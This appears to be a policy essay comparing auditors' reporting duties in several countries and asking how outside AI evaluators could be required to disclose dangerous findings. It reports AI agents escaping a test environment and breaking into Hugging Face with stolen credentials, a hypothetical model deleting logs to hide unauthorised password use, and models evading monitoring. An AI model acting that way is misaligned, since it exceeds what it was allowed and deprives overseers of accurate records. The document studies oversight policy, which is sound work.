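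Ten days before fining PwC, the FCA publicly censured another firm, MacIntyre Hudson (MHA), for breaching a different duty. Auditors of firms that hold clients' money or investments must regularly send the FCA a report listing every breach they find of the rules protecting those assets. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) to MHA, four of MHA's reports on two firms left out 25 breaches. MHA had noticed six of them but thought four of those didn't need reporting because the client had fixed three and was about to fix the fourth.

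Under Section 10A, a remedy generally ends the auditor's duty to report. MHA wrongly assumed the British rule worked similarly. The FCA didn't fine MHA, because the failings weren't deliberate or reckless, MHA hadn't profited from them and no investor had lost money.

### South Africa: report first, discuss afterwards

Section 45 of South Africa's Auditing Profession Act requires auditors to report a "reportable irregularity" when they have "reason to believe" that one has taken place or is taking place. The term covers unlawful acts or omissions by anyone responsible for managing the organisation, if they amount to fraud or theft, are likely to cause material financial loss to the organisation or to people such as its shareholders and creditors, or are a material breach of fiduciary duty.

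The procedure has two stages:

- The auditor sends a first report to the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA) without delay, and notifies the organisation's management board in writing within three days.
- The auditor then discusses the report with the management board and lets it respond. Within 30 days of the first report, the auditor sends a second one stating that there was no irregularity, that it has stopped and the organisation has dealt with the loss, or that it is continuing.

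IRBA must report continuing irregularities to the appropriate regulator. An auditor who fails to report commits a crime punishable by a fine or up to ten years in prison, and may also be liable to shareholders and creditors.

Suppose Walsh's company were South African, and its auditor found the email asking a customer to "put December on it". The auditor would have to write to IRBA as soon as it had reason to believe that managers were falsifying the accounts. The finance chief could still explain that the customers had agreed by telephone before the new year. That explanation would go into the second report, whereas in the United States it might prevent any report.

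IRBA received 109 first reports in the first quarter of 2025, and 108 second reports followed (IRBA, 2025). In 75 of those the irregularity was continuing, in 27 it wasn't, and in six it had never existed. The continuing cases most often involved company, income tax, pension and unemployment-insurance law. Others concerned higher education, labour relations and corruption. IRBA's list of industries for these reports includes churches, crèches and taxi associations, so the duty applies well beyond listed companies.

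South African auditors said that only 6% of the suspicions they reported turned out to be wrong. The true share could be higher, because auditors may not like to admit that they reported a client by mistake. But they don't seem to be reporting every vague worry to protect themselves, even though they could go to prison for staying silent.

The second reports also bear on the American accounting profession's claim that companies usually fix a problem once the auditor raises it. In South Africa, 69% of the irregularities were still going on after up to 30 days, even though companies faced referral to another regulator if they didn't fix them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a struggling business may have no money to pay its overdue tax, while an American auditor can hold up the accounts for months until the company corrects a false figure. Still, at most 31% of the South African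 irregularities had been fixed, and under the middle estimate of American frauds, companies would have to fix 91% for the profession's claim to explain why auditors make five reports a year.

### Australia: thousands of reports, and still too few

Under section 311 of Australia's Corporations Act, an auditor who has reasonable grounds to suspect a significant breach of the act must notify the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). The auditor must also report a lesser breach if they believe that commenting in the audit report or telling the directors won't deal with it adequately, and must report attempts to mislead, pressure or interfere with them. They must report as soon as practicable, and no later than 28 days after becoming aware of the circumstances. Failure to report is a criminal offence, and a disciplinary board can suspend or cancel an auditor's registration.

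Section 311 sets a low standard of evidence but covers a narrow range of subjects. If Walsh's company were Australian, section 311 would require its auditor to report the backdated contracts but not the sale of users' location data, because the sale breaks a privacy law and not the Corporations Act.

ASIC finished assessing 2,456 auditors' reports in the year to June 2025, down from 2,644 the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25*. The figures include reports made under section 311 and under similar duties for auditors of investment funds and licensed financial firms.

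Even so, when ASIC published its latest reviews in October 2025, it said that auditors needed to be more proactive in reporting significant breaches. Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC highlights financial reporting and audit findings for FY 2024-25* (2025) explains that the missing reports included ones about auditors' own independence. ASIC's *Reporting and audit update* describes a review of 48 auditors, almost a third of whom had probably broken the rules on rotating auditors or on prohibited relationships with clients. They didn't report these apparent breaches, even when ASIC prompted them.

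ASIC's commissioner Kate O'Rourke has also had to remind auditors to tell ASIC when they know that a company isn't filing its accounts, according to Broker News' *ASIC outlines financial reporting and audit focus for FY2025–26*. *ASIC flags ongoing reporting and audit shortcomings* (Umesh, 2026) reported that, a year after its criticism of auditors, ASIC was still warning that companies and auditors weren't meeting basic requirements.

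ASIC has little way of knowing how often auditors fail to report their suspicions. The Australian National Audit Office's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission’s Regulation of Registered Company Auditors* (2025) found that ASIC had examined 183 audits in five years, during which companies and other organisations filed 125,653 financial reports. Those examinations led to six investigations and one enforcement outcome. Over the same period, 88% of ASIC's enforcement outcomes against auditors were for unpaid levies or missing annual statements.

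It isn't clear that South Africa enforces its duty more strictly. Of the 21 cases that IRBA, the country's audit regulator, settled with fines between April and June 2025, none concerned a failure to report an irregularity. Most involved auditors who hadn't collected enough evidence.

### How the countries compare

| | United Kingdom | South Africa | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose auditors** | Those of financial firms regulated by the FCA | Those of any audited organisation | Those of companies, funds and licensed financial firms |
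| **Test** | Reasonable belief that the firm may have broken a requirement, in a way that may matter to the FCA | Reason to believe that a manager has committed fraud, theft or another serious unlawful act | Reasonable grounds to suspect a significant breach of the Corporations Act, or a lesser one not adequately dealt with |
| **Deadline** | As soon as practicable | Without delay; second report within 30 days | As soon as practicable, and within 28 days under section 311 |
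| **Recipient** | FCA | IRBA, which forwards continuing cases | ASIC |
| **Latest count** | Apparently unpublished | 109 first reports in January–March 2025 | 2,456 in 2024–25 |
| **Sanctions** | Fine with no fixed limit, public censure or disqualification | Fine or up to ten years in prison | Prosecution; suspension or loss of registration |

Only Australia has figures that allow a rough rate per audit. Companies and other organisations filed 23,616 financial reports in the year to June 2024, and auditors had checked about 95% of them. ASIC dealt with 2,644 reports from auditors that year, or about 12 for every 100 audits. The SEC receives about one 10A report a year for every 2,300 issuers, so the Australian rate is about 270 times as high.

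Part of the gap exists because the Australian count includes reports about investment funds and licensed firms that may not be among those audits. But even if only a tenth of the reports came from ordinary company audits, the Australian rate would be about 27 times the American one.

South Africa's figures can be compared with Australia's only per auditor. At the pace of one quarter in early 2025, which may not be typical, IRBA would receive about 436 first reports a year, or one for every eight registered auditors. Australia's rate is about five for every six. A lower rate is expected in South Africa because ordinary administrative breaches count there only if they are likely to cause a material loss.

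The rules must explain most of the difference in reporting between Australian and American auditors, because it's hard to believe that Australian companies break the law hundreds of times as often or that their auditors are that much braver. American auditors also have to act on suspicion alone, but most cases stop at the audit committee because Section 10A sets three conditions for a formal report.

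Of these conditions, the requirement of a material effect on the accounts probably excludes the most cases. If South African auditors had to report only irregularities that the organisation hadn't fixed, they would still have sent 75 of their 108 completed reports. Excluding remedied cases and false alarms removes less than a third of the reports, far too few to explain the gap between Australia and the United States. Many of the remaining 75 would presumably fail the American test because the irregularities don't distort anyone's accounts.

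American auditors may still be staying silent when they should report. The trigger can explain why the SEC receives five reports a year rather than thousands, but not whether it should receive five or 50. Australian auditors fail to make some required reports, even though their trigger is much lower.

### Useful reports and noise

ASIC assessed 2,849 breach reports in 2024–25, including 393 that didn't come from auditors. It referred 4% of the reports, or about 114, for action and took no further action on the other 96%. Since the 4% covers reports from all sources, anywhere from none to about 114 of the referrals could have begun with an auditor.

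Even if all 114 came from auditors, ASIC would have acted on only about 5% of their reports, compared with the 6% or so of public misconduct reports that it referred. That is a low rate for reports from professionals who have read the company's books. ASIC's limited resources may partly explain it, since ASIC says it doesn't investigate many of the reports it receives. A large share of the breaches may also have been real but minor, such as late accounts.

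By contrast, of the first 19 Section 10A reports that the SEC had finished with by 2003, eight led to charges. A high threshold for reporting produces better reports on average. But at five reports a year, that success rate gives the SEC only about two cases a year. ASIC would get more than that from auditors if it acted on one in 500 of their reports, although a referral inside ASIC is a much smaller step than SEC charges.

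The South African and Australian figures measure different kinds of noise. South African auditors withdrew 6% of their suspicions, so not many of their reports were plainly wrong. ASIC's 96% is the share of reports that weren't worth pursuing, which depends as much on the regulator's priorities and budget as on the auditor's judgement. IRBA's figures don't show what other regulators did with the continuing cases it sent them, so the South African reports might look just as unproductive by ASIC's measure.

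ASIC handles a larger volume of reports from liquidators, who wind up failed companies and must report suspected offences by company officers. In 2024–25 liquidators alleged misconduct in 9,239 initial reports. ASIC asked for a detailed follow-up in 1,293 of those cases, and it referred 16% of the follow-ups it assessed. If a regulator takes a short first report and asks for more evidence only in selected cases, it can set a low threshold for reporting without having to read a full file every time. South Africa's second report serves a similar purpose, except that the auditor sends one in every case.

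### The American attempt to make auditors look harder

The United States nearly changed its auditors' duties in a different way. In June 2023 the PCAOB proposed a standard on "noncompliance with laws and regulations" (NOCLAR). It would have required auditors to identify the laws that could materially affect a company's accounts if broken, look for signs of violations, assess what they found, and tell management and the audit committee.

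This would have had auditors search more widely and tell the company more, but it wouldn't have changed Section 10A's conditions for telling the SEC. Under the British rule, by contrast, an auditor who comes to suspect fraud must report it, although the FCA accepts that auditors aren't responsible for seeking out fraud or investigating it fully.

Investor advocates had pressed for years to change the existing standard. The PCAOB had adopted it from the accounting profession as a stopgap when it began work two decades earlier (Ho 2024, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*). The Consumer Federation of America argued that auditors often miss violations and that investors lose money as a result. It cited a calculation by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that fraud destroyed $830 billion of shareholders' wealth in 2021.

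That figure shows how much is at stake, but not how much of it auditors could save. A wider search would help only if the signs of fraud were in the places it added. It would also raise costs at every company, including the honest ones.

Audit firms, companies and stock exchanges opposed the plan because they thought that the existing rule worked and that the PCAOB would turn auditors into legal compliance officers. The second objection has some force, because an accountant who reads a company's environmental permits may not recognise a violation. It is weaker against a duty to report what an auditor already suspects, since PwC knew that something was badly wrong at LCF without needing a legal opinion.

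Donald Trump's election in November 2024 made it doubtful that the SEC, which must approve PCAOB standards, would accept this one. The PCAOB published staff guidance on the existing rules, and on 18 November a spokesperson confirmed that it would take no further action on the proposal that year. The US Chamber of Commerce had repeatedly asked for the proposal to be withdrawn. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, called the decision "a total capitulation to the large auditing firms".

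The PCAOB reopened the question on 23 June 2026. Under a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, it asked the public for the first time which standards it should work on, with comments due by 7 August. *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (Ho, 2026) lists NOCLAR among the possible projects. The board would reconsider the comments on the 2023 plan, compare its rule with those of other standard-setters, and look at the standard on fraud at the same time because the two overlap.

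Even the full 2023 proposal might not have sent the SEC many more reports. If it had doubled the number of serious violations that auditors notice, and companies had kept fixing the same share of them, the SEC would receive about ten reports a year instead of five. For the SEC to receive reports of suspicions, as the FCA, IRBA and ASIC do, Congress would have to change Section 10A, because that law sets the conditions for a report.

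## What outside evaluators of AI systems may and must disclose today

Section 10A requires an auditor who suspects an illegal act to follow a series of steps that can end in a report to the SEC. AI evaluators, the organisations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety claims, have no such duty. The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York require developers to report, but none requires evaluators to disclose their findings to anyone. What an evaluator may disclose depends mostly on its agreement with the developer.

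### What evaluators do and who pays for it

Until recently, evaluators often tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most severe risks may arise during that period. The risks also depend largely on how well the company monitors its models and how it responds to worrying behaviour. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

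In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information for a task. Apollo argues that nobody could have caught this by testing the final version, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wants "embedded" evaluators who work inside the company with an employee's access. Apollo has an interest in the answer because it does this kind of work, but the break-in is a good example for its case.

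METR, a nonprofit evaluator based in Berkeley, announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. That autumn, it carried out an assessment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, without taking payment from the company. Anthropic did give it free tokens, which are credits for using the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and tokens.

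Refusing fees removes one reason to please the developer, but METR still depends on the developer for access. A listed company must have an auditor and must explain publicly why an auditor leaves, whereas a developer can usually choose a different evaluator or give the same one less access next time.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, much as the audit firms of the 1990s sold consulting to the companies they audited. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and no settled system for funding them.

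### Anthropic's terms for METR

*An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says Anthropic has started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The second condition is hard to meet in full because the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

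METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions of sensitive material. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also describes this redaction power. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

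These terms are better for METR than those of the pilot earlier in the year that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In that pilot, METR wrote a private report for each participating developer, and the developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

If METR found something alarming at Anthropic, it could therefore publish its conclusion, and any government could read it. This form of reporting out is broader than anything Part 205 allows a lawyer. But METR is only permitted to do this, and the law doesn't require it to take the finding to Anthropic's board or to a government, or to publish it by a certain date.

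Evaluators also have their own reasons to be discreet. Developers would be unlikely to share sensitive information without confidentiality protections, and that information could leak. In 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

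### What METR can say about evidence it can't publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how these permissions work when the most important evidence stays secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

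For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

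Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and that they can't check it. A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic couldn't provide the unredacted version or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

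METR's position resembles that of a lawyer making a noisy withdrawal, who can signal a problem without describing it. Under the SEC's 2002 proposal, however, the lawyer would have signaled to the SEC, which could investigate and demand documents, while METR signals to the public, which can only ask for information.

An evaluator that has seen the private version of a document can also warn readers that the public version is misleading. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate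 that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The public statement was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. A duty to report false statements would probably not have covered it, and readers without access to the private report would have had no reason to question it. METR could correct the impression because its agreement allowed it to compare the two versions in public.

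METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports regularly. On 20 October it published a review of another part of the August report, on misalignment, which means models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. METR doesn't always object to what Anthropic withholds, and in a review published in March, METR (2026) found five redactions in an earlier Anthropic report mostly appropriate. Two months later METR (2026) wrote of the company's February report on automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Among other faults, it thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR wider access later that year, so METR's public criticism hadn't ended the relationship. The same may not be true for an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees, since METR is a nonprofit with plenty of donors.

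### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

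NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners and noted that it had acted voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

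Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. It pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

A hypothetical case shows how widely a dangerous finding could be shared under these terms. Suppose Okoro works for an evaluator that has the same agreement as Transluce. In her second week, she finds that a model OpenAI uses only internally has been deleting log entries, apparently to hide its use of passwords it wasn't supposed to have.

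- **Senior management.** Okoro can tell her contact at OpenAI. The agreement also lets her take disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to OpenAI's executives.
- **The board.** She can take the same kinds of disagreement to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.
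- **The public.** She can't publish the finding, because the agreement forbids publishing results about internal-only models. She can say that OpenAI's restrictions affected her conclusions, if they did so in a meaningful way.
- **A government.** Transluce's announcement mentions no route to one.

This is a reporting-up arrangement, and it is stronger than Part 205 in one respect. The directors receive the full findings however management has responded, so Okoro doesn't first have to decide whether the response is "appropriate". OpenAI has said that the committee can delay a model's release until the company deals with safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, adds that the committee can require the company to reduce risks.

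The main weakness is that the announcement sets no deadline for telling the committee about a danger. The right to escalate, as Transluce describes it, is for disputes about the conditions of the work. If the committee learns of the deleted logs only from the final report, the model could go on deleting logs for another month. The published terms don't oblige the evaluator to raise the matter at once or the committee to listen, though sensible ones surely would.

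The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a bigger gap. Apollo's case for embedding evaluators depends on the dangers of models the public can't yet use. These terms let an evaluator examine such a model, but if OpenAI's management and the committee both decide to do nothing, the evaluator has no agreed way to tell anyone else.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company's statement that an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

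The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody told him what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

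Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have good motives and still pass on something the company was entitled to keep secret, and a company can enforce a real policy more eagerly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what Korbak sent METR. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith through its listed channels, so a lot may depend on whether his messages to METR went through one of those channels.

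OpenAI continued to work with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. But employees who saw what happened to Korbak may now answer an evaluator's questions more cautiously, whatever the real reason for his dismissal. Corporate lawyers predicted a similar effect from noisy withdrawal, though in that case people would fear the adviser rather than their employer.

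### Who has to report under the law

The laws and agreements below were all written with developers in mind.

| | Who must report | What they must report, and when | Whom whistleblower protection covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and its code of practice** | The developer, to the European Commission's AI Office | Serious incidents, without undue delay; the code sets first deadlines of two to 15 days | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors' staff |
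| **California's SB 53** | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer's own employees who assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents |
| **New York's RAISE Act** (from 1 January 2027) | The developer, to the state | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Nobody under the act itself; the state's general law covers employees and some individual contractors |
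| **US government testing agreements** | Nobody by statute | The developer agrees to give access to its models | Nobody under the agreements themselves |

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, comes closest to covering Okoro's discovery. The critical safety incidents it defines include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If the deleted logs meet that description, OpenAI must report the incident to the state within 15 days.

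But the definition leaves out deception that happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If Okoro had set up a test to see whether the model would delete logs, and it had, OpenAI wouldn't have to report the result as an incident. The exception is reasonable, because without it developers would create a legal problem for themselves each time they tested a model properly. But it also excludes much of what evaluators find, since a large part of their work is provoking bad behaviour under controlled conditions. Some of these findings may still reach the state, because large developers have to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

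Okoro may report the incident herself, because SB 53 requires the state to accept reports from the public. She would do so at her own risk. The act bars a developer from using a contract to silence its "covered employees", but she works for someone else. SB 1047, a broader bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well.

Even for employees, SB 53 protects only disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. So even if Korbak was a covered employee with a serious danger to report, the law would not have protected him for telling METR, an outside evaluator.

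New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline than California does but places the duty on the same party. Whistleblowers there must rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law has covered individual contractors since 2022, but it is written for people working in an employer's business, and a salaried employee of an independent nonprofit doesn't fit that description well.

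In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that has already led to harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Deleted logs would not qualify unless they had led to such harm. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company, and allows five days for a first report.

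The code also says that signatories will have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found no suitable evaluator. The developer includes any available evaluators' reports in the file it sends to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. This resembles the first half of Section 10A's procedure, in which the company passes the auditor's findings to the regulator. The code has no equivalent of the second half, because an evaluator has no duty to send its report to the AI Office if the developer leaves it out or cuts it down.

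European law gives more protection to an evaluator who chooses to speak. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, whether or not the company employs them. Someone who reports properly to an authority isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Okoro would need reasonable grounds to believe that OpenAI had broken the act, not merely that the model was dangerous. If she worked in San Francisco, she might also struggle to get an American court to apply a European protection.

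The AI Act has one formal channel for warnings from outside a developer. A scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, may send the office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An evaluator could tell the panel about a finding but is not required to.

The US government's testing agreements avoid the problem because government staff do the testing themselves and don't need a private evaluator to report the findings to them. In 2024 the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. These pledges commit the developers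 but put no duty on the evaluators.

American securities law gives Okoro one more way to report what she found. An SEC rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection against retaliation extends to employees of a public company's private contractors. If the developer had told investors that its monitoring was reliable while knowing about the deleted logs, she could report that to the SEC whatever her contract said. If it had told investors nothing, she would probably have no securities violation to report, even though the model was dangerous.

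## Whether a reporting duty could bind AI evaluators

Congress could close that gap by requiring evaluators to report dangerous findings whether or not anyone has misled investors. Researchers, lawmakers and one developer have proposed ways to get safety findings out of AI companies, but they disagree about who should have to report them.

### What the proposals would require

Most proposals for AI reporting would have the developer report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies building the most capable, or "frontier", models report to the government, to one another and to independent experts. The reports would cover accidents, near misses, signs that a model can deceive people, and the results of outsiders' tests. The government would therefore learn an evaluator's findings only if the developer passed them on.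 Section 10A, by contrast, requires the auditor to send the report if the company doesn't.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a way of passing reports to everyone a flaw might affect. These measures would make reporting easier and safer for people who find flaws, but not compulsory.

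Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, follow the model of financial auditing more closely. They want independent auditors with deep access to a developer's secrets to check its safety claims and its conduct as a whole. Executives, the board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper, so it partly reflects what evaluators would like for themselves. A regulator with the full report would know more than the SEC learns from a company's summary of a 10A report. But a report at the end of an audit may come too late if the auditor discovers a danger in the first week.

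The White House has so far relied on promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to hire an independent external auditor and to have a committee of its directors evaluate the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

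In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Findings go up to the directors, as under Part 205, but the arrangement lacks the force of law. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

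Congress has three serious bills before it, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them.
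- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before release and rely on independent organisations for the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would largely avoid the question of an evaluator's duty to report, because the person who found the problem would already work for the government. It would also require developers to report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the other two bills, private organisations would see the evidence first, so a lot would depend on what they were required to do with it.

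A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress would explicitly require evaluators to report certain risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to notify it within 72 hours of completing an assessment that found an "imminent enumerated risk". The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

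The three-day reporting deadline starts only when the assessment ends. METR spent more than eleven weeks on its autumn assessment at Anthropic. An evaluator that found something terrible on the second day of a review that long could stay silent for over ten weeks without breaking the rule. The word "imminent" would also exclude most early warnings. Safety advocates attacked other parts of the draft, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would change it.

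### Why a duty might help

An evaluator may be the only outsider who knows about a danger, since a regulator can't ask about a model it has never heard of. Brundage's group point out that most outside assessments still rely on public information and released products, although a model can do harm without leaving the company.

Developers already have to report serious incidents in California and the European Union. But the developer decides whether an event counts as an incident, and it has the most to lose by deciding that it does. A second report from an evaluator with no product to launch would let the regulator compare the two accounts.

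Contracts are another reason for a statutory duty. Developers usually grant access on one-off terms that outsiders rarely see, and Brundage and colleagues say developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A statutory duty would override any promise of silence. An evaluator could then accept the strict confidentiality terms that developers reasonably want and still warn the government.

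Giving evaluators a right to report, and voiding any contract term against it, would be simpler than imposing a duty. That would be worth doing on its own, and few people could object. But Cramton and colleagues found that lawyers who are free to report almost always stay silent, and an evaluator that depends on a handful of developers for access has similar reasons not to report.

An evaluator with a duty to report could also tell an unhappy developer "I have no choice", as Cramton and colleagues wanted lawyers to be able to say. That works only if the regulator punishes evaluators who fail to report and the duty covers everyone who evaluates AI systems. If it covered only registered evaluators, a developer could give its most sensitive testing to an unregistered consultant.

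### Why a duty might backfire

The most immediate risk of a reporting duty is that developers would give evaluators less access. Suppose new models have 100 seriously dangerous flaws, and evaluators with voluntary access find 60 of them. In 80% of those cases, or 48, the developer fixes the flaw or a government hears about it. A duty to report might raise that share to 95%, which would be 57 flaws if evaluators still found 60. But if nervous developers restricted access so much that evaluators found only 40, the number fixed or reported to a government would be 38, ten fewer than without the duty.

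On these invented figures, the duty does more good than harm only if evaluators still find at least 51 flaws. If developers currently deal with only 40% of the flaws evaluators tell them about, the break-even point drops to 26. The case for adding a duty to voluntary access therefore depends on how often developers ignore their evaluators, which outsiders don't know.

The best reply is to make evaluators' access compulsory too. A listed company can't punish auditors as a group for Section 10A, because it must have an auditor. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories argue that voluntary transparency will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). They want auditing to be mandatory and independent.

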